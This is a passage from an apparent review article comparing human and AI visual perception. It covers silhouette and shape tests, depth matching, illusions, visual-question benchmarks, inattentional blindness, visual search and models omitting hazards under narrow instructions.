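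They also measured how often two observers who both got a picture wrong gave the same wrong name. Error consistency counts a person who calls a mug a bottle and a network that calls it a truck as agreeing, since both are wrong. The two measures can give different results. When contrast was very low, people largely got the same pictures wrong but seldom gave them the same wrong name.

Of the 31 models tested, those trained on images paired with text were the most consistently human-like. Convolutional networks resembled people more than vision transformers did on moderately hard pictures, but less on very hard ones, where the convolutional networks' errors had almost nothing in common with people's. A study using only mild distortions would therefore have ranked the two designs in the opposite order from one using only severe distortions. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people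 agreed with each other, although most of the 31 were older designs and none was a large commercial model.

Training with text also seems to help when part of an object is hidden. Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025) covered parts of natural images and asked people and models to categorise them quickly. Vision-language models did better than people on heavily covered images, while the accuracy of most vision-only models fell steeply.

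### Two studies of silhouettes

Two studies published within about a month of each other in 2026 seem to disagree about whether machines can recognise an object from its silhouette. In one, published in *iScience* in September, Kato, He and colleagues tested more than 200 networks. According to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, they altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, some became patches of texture with no outline, and some were packed with many small objects so that the inner details survived but the usual outline didn't. No network matched the human pattern across all these conditions, and every network did worse than people when only the overall silhouette was left.

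In a follow-up experiment, Kato, He and colleagues filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still recognised them easily, but most networks did not, giving answers such as crossword puzzle, window screen, chain mail or nematode. Networks trained on images with text were more human-like overall, but they lost that advantage when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue. According to Deutschlandfunk (2026), He told reporters that today's models are much less human-like than people often assume, even though they learned from vast numbers of photographs that people took. If He is right, photographs chosen by people are not enough to produce human-like perception, which counts against the view that such photographs explain why networks resemble us.

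A month earlier, *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) had reported that 34 of 45 models named silhouettes more accurately than people. The models were 15 vision encoders, 7 openly available vision-language models and 23 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The test used 80 of the silhouettes from the 2018 texture study and the answers ten people had given in that study. Error consistency between pairs of these people averaged 0.489, which served as the human ceiling. Only four models, all closed, reached it.

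| Observer | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 0.719 | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.775 | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.775 | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.762 | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.851 | 0.493 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.787 | 0.482 |
| CLIP (encoder) | 0.750 | 0.453 |
| DINOv2 (encoder) | 0.800 | 0.441 |
| SigLIP (encoder) | 0.838 | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.812 | 0.329 |
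| ResNet-50 (encoder) | 0.738 | 0.315 |

The choice of models explains part of the disagreement. The four that reached the ceiling are large commercial systems that answer in text, and dpa-AFX mentions no such systems among the 200 networks. But the choice of models can't explain all of it, because nine encoders also beat human accuracy in Athreya and Malladi's test. One was ResNet-50, an ordinary convolutional network trained on labelled photographs.

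How the encoders answered probably matters more. Athreya and Malladi gave each encoder a probe trained on the other 80 silhouettes in the set, about five per category. The probe could therefore use any difference in how the network represented cat and dog silhouettes, even if the network's own labels would have been wrong. In Kato and He's follow-up, the networks apparently had to answer with their own labels, since "chain mail" and "nematode" are both ImageNet categories. The 2018 study supports this explanation. Convolutional networks that answered with their own labels did much worse than people on the same set of silhouettes, whereas ResNet-50 with a probe did slightly better. So networks can contain enough information about shape to tell silhouettes apart without using it to label pictures.

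Probes can't explain the success of the closed models, which read the 16 options and replied in text. These models had some advantages over people, who saw each picture for only a fifth of a second in the original experiment. The images have also been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. Memorising the correct labels would raise accuracy, but it wouldn't produce human errors. All four models at the ceiling gave people's most common answer more often than the correct one, so they seem to share some human mistakes.

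The line between these four and the rest is not sharp. Gemini 3 Flash Preview missed the ceiling by 0.007 on a test of only 80 pictures, and the ceiling is an average over pairs of people whose scores ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. The gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor, Claude Opus 4.7, is much larger, and the newer model was more accurate. Across all 45 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and error consistency was only 0.38, so companies can't count on more accurate models making more human-like errors.

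The two studies therefore conflict less than their headlines suggest. Neither shows how the best models would classify the images made of crosses. A black silhouette has little surface pattern for a network to use, but a cat made of crosses also looks like a crossword. Claude Opus 4.6 may fail on the same silhouettes as people and still call that cat a crossword puzzle.

### Tests of the whole shape

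A network that recognises even a plain silhouette may not be using the whole shape. It might recognise an elephant from the curve of its trunk alone. Baker and Elder (2022) tested this in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape* by cutting animal silhouettes in half, flipping the lower half and rejoining the pieces. This kept most of the local features but broke up the overall shape. They concluded that networks were largely insensitive to how the parts fit together. The method is weaker for symmetrical shapes, because flipping half of one may hardly change it.

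Doshi, Konkle and colleagues designed a stricter test in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square tiles that can be arranged to show either of two objects, such as a wolf or an elephant. The generator started from random noise and removed it in small steps. At each step, it calculated one change that would make the first arrangement look more like a wolf and another that would make the second look more like an elephant, then combined the two.

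The two pictures in each pair consist of the same tiles in different arrangements, and a network earns a point only if it names both correctly. A network that ignored the arrangement would give the same answer twice and fail. With nine categories, guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81. The best of 86 models approached human scores, but models with similar accuracy on ImageNet scored very differently on this test. For example, two vision transformers of the same size and design had ImageNet accuracies of 76% and 75%. The one trained on category labels named both pictures correctly in 24% of pairs, compared with 78% for the one trained to match pictures with text.

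That result complicates Kayyam's call for new architectures, because the same design scored low or high depending on its training. A design that lets distant parts of an image interact may be necessary, but it isn't sufficient. Doshi and colleagues also found that training methods that raise shape bias had little or no effect on the anagram score. Across models, the anagram score was a better predictor than shape bias of how well a network performed on noisy images and how much it relied on an object rather than its background.

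The text-trained network that did well on anagrams was a version of SigLIP, the encoder that beat people on silhouettes but had an error consistency with them of only 0.365. If the two versions behave alike, a network can recognise whole shapes well and still get different pictures wrong from the ones people do.

Another test measures whether an observer can join separate pieces of an outline. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on naming objects from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels. People saw highly fragmented black-and-white versions first, so they could not rely on having seen the objects more clearly. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) reports that people did well even with little of the outline, while most networks barely beat chance. Only networks trained on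 about 5 billion images began to approach human performance. A person making three glances a second for 16 hours a day would need about 79 years to collect that many views, so people must learn this skill from far fewer views, though perhaps more useful ones.

People also recognised objects more easily when the fragments had a direction, like short dashes along the edge. Networks that shared this preference did better at the task, and the preference became stronger with more training images. Huh and colleagues would expect this kind of convergence with scale. However, this result shows only that large networks come to share one human preference, not that they share the rest of human perception.

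An object's outline is also only part of its shape, and shading shows how the surface curves towards or away from the viewer. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) describes 120,000 images of computer-modelled objects with substituted textures, made to test the effect of such cues. When the images contained only an outer contour and a texture, five leading networks named the object's shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. People named the shape in 87% and the texture in 56%.

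The tasks differed, because the researchers told people whether to name the shape or the texture, while a network gave its answer to the image as a whole. Even so, the networks recognised either the shape or the texture in 61% of trials, and people recognised shape alone more often than that. The figures also illustrate the problem with ratios that Kim and colleagues described. Shape makes up 56% of the networks' correct answers and 61% of people's, and this small difference doesn't show that people were far better at recognising both cues.

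### What answers reveal about mechanism

A mismatch in errors usually says more about mechanism than a match does. If a network repeatedly fails on pictures that people name with ease, such as a cat made of crosses, it can't be using the available information as people do. When a person and a network fail on the same picture, the picture may simply be ambiguous. Athreya and Malladi show that, with human accuracy measured separately for each picture, error consistency can also take the form

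κ = 2 Cov(*m*, *p*) / (1 − *c*_exp),

where *m* is 1 if the model names a picture correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *p* is the share of people who name it correctly, and Cov is the covariance between them. The score therefore measures whether a model struggles with the pictures that people find hard. Different processes can struggle with the same inputs, just as Quicksort and Mergesort both take longer on longer lists.

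A model that saw objects as people do should resemble people across different tasks, but the models in Athreya and Malladi's study often didn't. Claude Opus 4.6's errors on silhouettes were the most human-like, yet when asked to pick the odd one out of three objects, it made the usual human choice only 40% of the time. Always picking the same position would have matched that choice 39% of the time, while people's own choices were 86% consistent when researchers repeated the test. Models' rankings on different tasks were only weakly to moderately correlated (0.15 to 0.62).

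Researchers have to look inside a network or change it to learn how it reaches its answers. Doshi and colleagues first checked whether a network could solve the anagrams just by reading small features where two tiles meet. They tested BagNets, networks that can use only small areas of an image. BagNets named up to 61% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly but no more than 5.5% of anagram pairs, so these small features are not enough to solve the anagrams.

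They then altered DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels that had named 61% of the pairs. Its score fell sharply when they let each patch in a middle layer draw information only from patches one or two steps away, but hardly changed when they blocked only those nearby patches. DINOv2 therefore depends on combining distant parts of the image, mostly in its middle layers. Limiting attention to nearby patches had a smaller effect on the transformer trained with category labels, which had scored 24%.

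Naming experiments alone could not have revealed this, because they record only the final answer. For the same reason, they don't show whether people, who also do well on anagrams, combine the tiles in anything like the way DINOv2 does.

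## Tests of depth, geometry, illusions and simple visual questions

People can usually recognise an unfamiliar mug from above after seeing it only from the side. This requires some grasp of its three-dimensional shape, which naming everyday objects from a short list often does not. Until recently, vision networks were much worse than people at recognising unfamiliar objects from new viewpoints.

### Matching objects across viewpoints

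*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tested people and networks on sets of three pictures. Two pictures show one object from different viewpoints and the third shows a different object, which the observer has to pick out. Some of the objects were familiar, such as chairs and tables. Others were meaningless computer-generated shapes, and knowing the names of objects was no help with these. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials online.

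The most successful network, VGGT, learned from groups of photographs taken at different places in the same scene. It was trained to estimate where each camera was and how far away each point in the picture was. People get similar information from having two eyes and moving around. VGGT is a general-purpose transformer with no built-in rules about geometry or objects.

VGGT had no training in picking the odd one out, so Bonnen and colleagues read its choice from a by-product of its depth estimates. For each pixel, the network outputs a depth and a confidence value *c*. If the depth is wrong by *e*, the training penalty is roughly

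*c* *e* − α log *c*,

where α is a constant. High confidence makes an error more costly, and low confidence carries a cost of its own. The penalty is smallest when *c* = α/*e*, so training makes the network confident where its errors are likely to be small. Two views of the same chair contain matching points, which should raise confidence, while pictures of two different chairs don't. The researchers ran VGGT on each pair of pictures and took the odd one out to be the picture whose pairs produced the lowest confidence.

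On a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect, VGGT scored 83.0% and people scored 78.9%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Three other networks trained on multiple views were less accurate than people, so this kind of training doesn't guarantee human-level accuracy. DINOv2 scored only 28.5%, but VGGT uses it as an encoder, so its output must contain enough information about shape for VGGT to extract. DINOv2's score was based on how similar its representations of the pictures were, and those similarities don't reliably group views of the same object.

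VGGT's confidence also predicted which trials people would get wrong. For each trial, the researchers calculated how far the network's confidence in the matching pair exceeded its confidence in the other two pairs, then sorted the trials into 30 groups by this margin. People were right 63.0% of the time in the group with the smallest margin and 92.5% in the group with the largest. Across the groups, the correlation between the margin and human accuracy was 0.83.

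The researchers predicted people's reaction times from the earliest of VGGT's 24 layers at which the right answer appeared and then stayed the same. People took about 3.2 seconds on average when VGGT solved a trial in its early layers and about 4.2 seconds when it solved it in its late ones, and the correlation between layer and reaction time was 0.80. Both correlations compare averages over many trials, which removes most of the random variation. With confidence held constant, the correlation between layer and reaction time was only 0.16, though too consistent to be chance.

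Bonnen and colleagues accept that the match may arise because the same puzzles are hard for both people and VGGT, not because both solve them the same way. People solve these puzzles partly by looking back and forth between the pictures, while VGGT processes every part of each picture at the same sharpness in a single pass.

Some commercial models are now better than people at judging where things are. *FlowBench* (2026) contains questions about a scene after something in it has moved. On questions that depended on a set distance, such as how many objects were near another, people were right 71.3% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 85.6%. The gap was smaller on questions about which object was closer or further left (87.2% for people and 94.2% for the model). People and models answered different sets of questions, so these comparisons are approximate.

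When a movement changed which objects were in front of which, people were right only 54% of the time, and every error was the answer that had been correct before the movement. A model that avoids this mistake is more accurate than a person but less human-like.

### Is a language of geometry still needed?

People notice right angles, parallel lines and symmetry with little or no schooling. Earlier convolutional networks lacked this sensitivity, and their responses to shapes looked more like those of other primates. To explain the difference, some cognitive scientists proposed that people have a mental "language of geometry" that builds shapes from simple parts according to rules. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues, 2026) compared models based on this idea with recent networks in three tests.

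The first test used data from 330 people who had looked for the odd one out among nine quadrilaterals, eight of which were the same shape at different sizes and rotations. The faster and more accurately people found it, the more different the researchers took the two shapes to be. The symbolic model checks each shape for 22 properties, such as whether a given angle is a right angle or two given sides are parallel, and counts how many differ. A square and a rectangle differ in 4 properties, and a square and a slanted rhombus in 8. For the networks, the researchers measured the distance between the representations of two shapes, averaged over sizes and rotations.

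The best networks' distances correlated with the human results at nearly 0.9, compared with 0.68 for the symbolic model. Adding the symbolic model to a network called DINOv3 did not improve predictions of the human results. The comparison somewhat favours the networks, because the researchers picked the layer of each one that matched people best, while the symbolic model had nothing to adjust. But the result doesn't depend on a single network, since every network trained on the largest image collection, with about 2 billion images, beat the symbolic model. The networks trained on ImageNet all did worse than the symbolic model.

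The second test used 68 more varied line drawings. In the original experiment, 125 adults had memorised a shape, waited two seconds and then found it among six. The symbolic model predicts how long this takes from the length of the shortest set of drawing instructions that would produce the shape. A square is easy to describe in this way, because it repeats one line and one turn four times. For the networks, the researchers added up how distracting the five wrong options should be:

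distraction = 1/*d*₁ + 1/*d*₂ + … + 1/*d*₅,

where each *d* is the distance between the target's representation and that of one wrong option. Five options at distance 10 give a distraction of 0.5. Moving one of them to distance 1 raises it to 1.4, so a single close lookalike matters more than several poor ones.

After correction for the brightness of the drawings, the best network's distraction score correlated at 0.54 with people's times, again better than the symbolic model alone. Combining the two raised the correlation to 0.71, against a human ceiling of 0.90. Pajot and colleagues conclude that networks lack some of the rule-based understanding that the symbolic model describes. The improvement may instead have come from combining two different measures, since the distraction score measures how easily the target could be confused with the other options, while instruction length measures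 how complicated the target is. A complicated shape may be harder to remember for two seconds whatever the alternatives, and the distraction score wasn't designed to capture that.

In the third test, networks had to match photographs of 24 things with drawings made from a few lines, ellipses, triangles and rectangles, such as a fish made of an ellipse and a triangle. For each photograph, the researchers ranked all the drawings by how close the network's representation of each one was to its representation of the photograph. The best network ranked the right drawing 2.2 on average, compared with 12.5 for random ranking. The researchers assigned people a rank of 1 without testing them, because the set included only drawings that people could easily name.

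In the first two tests, networks became more human-like mainly through training on more images. In the third, the training method mattered more, although networks trained by different methods also tended to have training sets of different sizes. A larger collection of images probably contains more geometric figures, perhaps including some like those in the tests. Photographs of buildings also contain many right angles. Early humans were making geometric marks at least 73,000 years ago, without such surroundings to learn from. Pajot and colleagues therefore argue that a network could fully explain the human ability only if it developed the same ability without seeing these products of human culture.

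They also favour keeping the language of geometry as a high-level description of what a network or brain computes. The experiments neither require nor rule out this view. For quadrilaterals, a network predicts human behaviour better than the symbolic model does. But 22 named properties are much easier to understand than a network's representation, and they might help explain why the network succeeds.

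### Illusions and unnatural pictures

Illusions are a useful test because a system that measured an image accurately would not experience them. Several kinds of network reproduce human illusions, including illusions of brightness, in their internal responses or in the images they produce. Asking a vision-language model what it sees is less informative because descriptions of famous illusions are common in its training data.

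In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models on six classic illusions, including the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. All five models could name the illusions and give the textbook answers. The researchers then altered the figures so that the textbook answers became wrong, for instance by making the two central circles different sizes. The models answered correctly for only 24% of the altered figures. Across the original and altered figures together, they were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

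A person fooled by the original Ebbinghaus figure says that the circles differ in size. The models' usual answer was that they were equal, whether or not this was true, so their answers reflected neither the illusion nor the actual sizes. Measuring a network's internal activity, as neuroscientists do with primates, avoids this problem.

Image generators can also be tested without asking them questions. Many are trained to predict how to remove noise that engineers have added to a picture, and the size of the error is called the prediction loss. The loss should be lower for pictures that fit the patterns in the training data. In *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, Fukiage (2026) used 25 image and video generators to test whether this loss tracks what people find unnatural.

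The loss for a single picture turned out to be a poor guide. It depends heavily on how complicated the picture is, so removing an object's shadow can lower the loss even though the scene now looks wrong. Fukiage therefore compared an original picture with an altered version that contained nearly the same elements:

*u* = *L*(altered) − *L*(original),

where *L* is the loss averaged over many noise levels and random draws. If *u* is positive, the generator has more trouble with the altered picture.

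Some of the alterations were based on the Thatcher illusion. An upright face looks grotesque if its eyes and mouth are flipped upside down, but people hardly notice the change when the whole face is inverted. On a standardised scale, the alteration lowered people's ratings of naturalness by 2.73 for upright faces and 1.09 for inverted ones. The loss for the five most human-like generators rose by 2.44 and 0.91 respectively.

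Across individual pairs of faces, the best generator's loss differences correlated at 0.84 with people's ratings. Much of this correlation came from the general difference between upright and inverted faces. With that difference removed, no generator exceeded 0.53.

Fukiage also altered the lighting in computer-made scenes by mirroring either the floor, which swapped the shadows or reflections, or the central object. The best correlation in this test was 0.64 and the median was 0.33. People readily noticed a wrong shadow when the object was a teapot, whose spout and handle make its direction obvious, but overlooked similar errors with less distinctive shapes. The generators' losses followed the same pattern, so a generator that penalised every physical impossibility equally would match people less well.

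The loss no longer matched people's judgments when it came to reflections. People strongly disliked a reflection whose colour was slightly wrong, but the error barely raised the loss. Larger generators were more sensitive to misplaced reflections but agreed no better with people about which ones looked wrong. Sensitivity to errors is therefore not enough to make a generator human-like, because people care about some errors much more than others.

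### Questions that people find easy

In 2024 and 2025, vision-language models did badly on many simple visual questions. Vo and colleagues cite a score of 58% on BlindTest, a 2024 set of such questions, and a best score of 31% on HallusionBench, which included altered pictures and misleading questions. In 2025 they tested five models on familiar things with one feature changed, such as an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models counted the changed features correctly 17% of the time.

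Scores on a recent test are much higher. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions, some with images and some without. In two of them, models had to count the mugs in the foreground with no steam rising from them and name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test includes only questions that people find easy but that at least one of five models from early 2026 had got wrong at least once in four attempts.

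The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The questions come in groups of four similar ones. When the models had to be right consistently across a group and on repeated attempts, their average score fell to 86%. Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time and makes its errors at random will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. But consistency still matters to anyone who wants a model to work unattended.

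Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*, and extra reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text. The older tests used different questions, so their scores can't show exactly how much models have improved. But Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on this test within six months.

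Models do far worse when the answer depends on what a scene implies. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested people and 25 models on 522 questions about photographs and videos, such as why someone stops chasing a bus. People answered 93.1% correctly, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6% correctly. Without the pictures, Astra's score fell to 6.6%, so general knowledge alone was little help.

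Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples that three leading models got wrong on all three attempts. One shows a long library shelf and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but the models answered that there was too little space. Another shows horses pulling a plough on taut chains, which the models said were slack.

The test's reviewers kept only questions whose answers they all agreed on, which probably raised the human score. This filtering should also have made the questions clearer for models, so it can't easily explain a gap of nearly 40 points. Guo and colleagues traced 53% of the models' failures to perception and only 5% to reasoning. The most common single cause, at 21%, was missing the decisive visual cue. Models can therefore answer nearly all the questions on *Humanity's First Exam*, most of which specify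 what to look for, and still miss what matters in a scene when they have to find it themselves.

Counting also remains difficult. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested eight models on 21 visual abilities. On 62% of the counting questions, every model failed every attempt, compared with 16% of questions overall. These figures exclude GPT-6 Astra, a later addition that ranked first or joint first in 14 of the 21 abilities.

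### When memory overrides the picture

A model can read an image correctly and still answer a question about it wrongly. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) tested models on problems presented as diagrams and checked whether they had also transcribed each diagram correctly. In 68% of the wrong answers, the transcription was exact, so the mistake must have come later. For one version of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the transcription was exact in 115 of 144 errors, and the model also failed the other 29 problems when it received them as text. Some of the errors that Kelly and colleagues attribute to visual perception could likewise come from how a model uses the information after receiving it.

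Vo and colleagues found a likely example of this in pictures of animals with an extra leg. They used an image generator to make pictures of 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. The five models had counted correctly in every unaltered picture they were shown, but they gave the right number of legs for these animals only 2% of the time. Across all the altered pictures in the study, including flags and chessboards, 76% of the models' answers would have been right for the familiar version.

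To find out where information about the extra leg was lost, the researchers trained a probe to predict the number of legs from the output of vision encoders, and the probe was right 95% of the time. They concluded that the encoders' output includes the extra leg, but that the language model may override this information with what it has memorised about birds and dogs.

This explanation is an inference, since the researchers did not observe the override inside a model. The five models are closed to outsiders, so the probed encoders presumably came from other, openly available models. The probe might also have learned to detect traces of the editing instead of the leg itself. Other results still point to memory. Adding the subject's name to the picture, such as "Adidas" above a four-striped logo, made the models count slightly worse. Telling them to check their answers or to rely only on the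 image barely helped.

The rest of the picture also made models more likely to give the familiar answer. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, leaving only the object or detail to be counted, average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%. They suggest that models would count better if they could crop images accurately themselves. One of the five models, o4-mini, was given tools to crop and zoom but used them for only 30% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by two percentage points.

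## Experiments and systems that look selectively

Vision-language models sometimes get a detail wrong even when asked about it directly. People seldom do that, but they regularly miss large objects in plain view while busy with something else. This blindness matters to engineers because it comes from the same selectivity that greatly reduces how much the human visual system has to process.

### What busy people miss

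In 1975 the psychologists Neisser and Becklen used a half-silvered mirror to superimpose two films, one of a hand-slapping game and one of three men passing a basketball. Viewers pressed a button at every slap or every pass, and could easily follow one game while ignoring the other. When the hand-slappers stopped and shook hands, only one of the 24 viewers mentioned it unprompted. In a later film from Neisser's group, a woman with an open umbrella walked through a basketball game for about four seconds, and 6 of 28 viewers reported her. People who watched without a task always noticed her.

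Everyone in these superimposed films looked transparent, which might have made the woman hard to see. In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) therefore compared transparent films with films shot in a single take, in which everyone looked solid. They asked 192 people to count the passes made by a team in white or a team in black. Partway through, a woman with an umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit crossed the scene for five seconds. Overall, 46% of viewers missed her, including a third of those who watched the solid films. Some viewers had to count bounce and aerial passes separately, and this harder task reduced the share who noticed her from 64% to 45%.

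Which team's passes people counted also affected whether they noticed the gorilla. The gorilla suit was black, and 58% of people counting the black team's passes noticed it, compared with 27% of those counting the white team's. People doing this task seem to filter what they see by appearance more than by location. The gorilla crossed the path of the ball, yet Simons reports in *But Did You See the Gorilla?* that some people looked right at it without seeing it. Warning people doesn't prevent such misses. Simons made a second film in 2010 for viewers who expected a gorilla, and they watched for it so intently that they overlooked other unexpected events.

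In a related failure, which psychologists call change blindness, people miss a difference between one view and the next. Viewers often fail to notice two people in a photograph exchanging heads if the exchange happens during an eye movement. A blank screen between the original picture and the altered one also makes large changes hard to detect. Simons and Chabris describe an experiment in which people were giving directions to a researcher when a passing door briefly hid the researcher. A different person took the researcher's place behind the door, and the people giving directions often didn't notice.

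Someone who doesn't report the gorilla may have seen it and forgotten it, or seen something and decided not to mention it. Forgetting is unlikely, because when researchers stopped the umbrella film with the woman halfway across the court, only 7% of viewers mentioned her, although she was in the last image they saw. The evidence that people hold back is better. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 25,000 people. In the first, people judged which arm of a cross was longer while a red line appeared to one side for a fifth of a second. Of those who said they had noticed nothing unusual, 63.6% then correctly said which side the line had been on, where guessing would give 50%.

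In some experiments, Nartker and colleagues also asked people who had seen no extra object whether they had noticed anything. This let them separate people's ability to detect an object from their willingness to say so. If *H* is the rate of correct "yes" answers, *F* is the rate of false ones, and z converts a rate into standard deviations, then

sensitivity *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

caution *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)].

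When an object crossed the screen for five seconds, *H* was 0.71 and *F* was 0.073. These rates give a *d′* of 2.0 and a *c* of 0.45. A positive *c* means that people tend to answer "no" whether or not anything is there.

The people who denied noticing the object had retained very little about it, though. In the same experiment, they could tell its shape with a *d′* of 0.23, or about 55% accuracy for an unbiased guesser. In an earlier study, *Now or never* (2019), people who hadn't noticed the object did about as well as chance at picking its shape, but the margins of error were about six percentage points, so the study could easily have missed such a small effect. As a group, people who don't notice an object seem to retain a little information about it.

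### Searching a crowded display

Attention also limits people who know exactly what they are looking for. A red T among black Ts "pops out", and people find it about as fast among 32 letters as among four. A red T among red Ls and black Ts takes longer to find as more letters are added, because neither colour nor shape alone identifies it. The classic explanation is that people register simple features such as colour across the whole scene at once, but must move their attention around the display to combine features. Colour still guides this search, since people can skip the black letters.

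Wick's *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) compared models with a public set of about 76,000 human trials. In the harder kind of search, each extra item added 9.2 milliseconds to people's reaction time when the target was present and 25.7 when it was absent. People can stop searching once they find the target, but they have to check more of the display before they can conclude that it is absent.

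Models have no comparable reaction time, so Wick counted the tokens that some models produce while reasoning. If a model searches item by item, the count should rise with the number of letters in the hard search and stay flat in the easy one. Wick tested this with 400 displays of letters and six model configurations.

GPT-5.5 behaved as predicted. In the hard search, it used about five more tokens for each extra letter when the target was present. In the easy search, no model's token count rose by more than half a token per letter. Across 16 combinations of search type, display size and presence of the target, GPT-5.5's average token count correlated at 0.73 with people's average reaction time. Every model answered the easy search perfectly. In the hard search with 32 letters, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were right 98% of the time, while the older GPT-4o and o4-mini did little better than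 guessing.

Wick also found that GPT-5.5 departed from the human pattern, as its token count rose faster when the red T was present (5.0 tokens per letter) than when it was absent (2.9). Wick infers that models don't sweep through the whole display before answering "no". But the same model followed the human order when it had to find a black T among black Ls, with its count rising by 12.5 tokens per letter when the T was absent and 3.8 when it was present. That ratio of 3.3 is not far from the 2.8 that people showed in the coloured displays. The reversal may therefore depend more on the display than on how models search in general.

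People and models differ more clearly in which searches are hard for them. A tilted bar pops out among vertical ones, so people should find it easy to confirm that no bar is tilted. This was the hardest case for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 always answered correctly but used a median of 241 tokens, compared with 69 in the mirror-image task of looking for a vertical bar among tilted ones. Claude Opus 4.8 adjusts how much it reasons and hardly reasoned here. It was right in 51 of 100 trials, compared with 96 in the mirror-image task. The questions also differed by a word ("tilted" or "vertical"), which may account for part of the gap.

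Token counts are an imperfect substitute for time. They depend on how a company trained its model to write as well as on how hard a picture is, and they are of little use for studying a model that answers without reasoning. They also aren't evidence that a model is looking around a picture, because its encoder has usually processed the whole picture before the first reasoning token appears. The model therefore does any item-by-item search on a stored description of the picture.

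### Hazards that models leave out

Experts can also miss conspicuous objects when they are looking for something else. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, cites an experiment in which radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. Researchers had added a matchbook-sized gorilla to one scan, and 83% of the radiologists failed to report it, although many had looked directly at it. Shin tested whether a narrow task has a similar effect on AI models.

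Shin wrote 64 short radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung with pressure building in the chest. Four models received every case with each of three instructions. The table gives the share of cases in which the models mentioned the dangerous finding.

| Model | "Report all clinically significant findings" | "Provide a detailed work-up of the nodule" | "Report only the nodule" |
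|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

Shin defines the *inattentional gap* as the reporting rate under the open instruction minus the rate under the narrow one. It counts only cases in which the model reports the finding under the open instruction, so a lack of ability can't explain the omission. For GPT-4o and the nodule work-up, the gap was 0.92.

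The zeros in the last column are weak evidence of anything like blindness, because the instruction told the models to mention nothing else. The work-up figures are more worrying, because doctors might well ask for a work-up, and that request doesn't tell the model to leave anything out. The models also completed the work-up they were given in 91% of cases.

The length of the answer seems to affect whether models mention the danger. In a further test, asking a single question about the nodule reduced reporting from 100% to nearly zero, and the average reply shrank from 1,770 characters to 189. With three questions, the replies grew longer and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the danger in 88% of cases, but the OpenAI models still never mentioned it.

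Shin then repeated the gorilla experiment more directly by placing a star or a faint disc on chest images and asking models to count the ribs. GPT-4o never mentioned the star while counting but nearly always did when asked to describe everything. The two Claude models mentioned it in about half of the counting trials. Shin used only 12 base images, two of which turned out not to be X-rays, though excluding those two didn't change the direction of the results.

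Larger models and models that reason before answering did not reliably do better. On 24 of the written cases, GPT-5's replies never mentioned the danger under a narrow instruction, but many were empty, which left as few as nine cases to compare. Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies mentioned it in at most 9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.8's replies did so in 83% to 96%, and the rate was still 96% when the instruction counted any such mention as a failure. Shin suspects that companies differ in how they balance obedience against safety in training. If so, developers can remove much of this gap by changing their training.

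These results show that models fail to report something, which is different from failing to perceive it. In the written cases, the dangerous finding was part of the text the model processed. In the picture test, GPT-4o could describe the star, so its encoder must be able to capture it. Many encoders process a picture without access to the instruction. If GPT-4o's encoder works this way, it produces the same output for both tasks, and the star must be lost at a later stage of processing.

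Simons and Chabris asked their viewers four increasingly specific questions, ending with whether they had seen a gorilla or a woman with an umbrella. Only one person who had reported nothing at the first question reported the event at a later one. By contrast, a model's answer to a broader question usually includes the hazard. But the model's test is easier, because it gets the whole case again with the new question, while the viewers had to answer after their film had ended.

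### How AdaptiveNN decides where to look

A vision-language model that omits a hazard has usually still processed the whole picture, so it has the main drawback of looking selectively (missing things) without the main benefit (less computing). Looking selectively could save a lot of computing, because the work of processing a whole image grows at least in proportion to the number of pixels. A street scene of 900 by 1,600 pixels takes more than 1,800 times as much computing as a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit. If a network examines only a few small patches, the amount of computing depends mainly on the number of patches.

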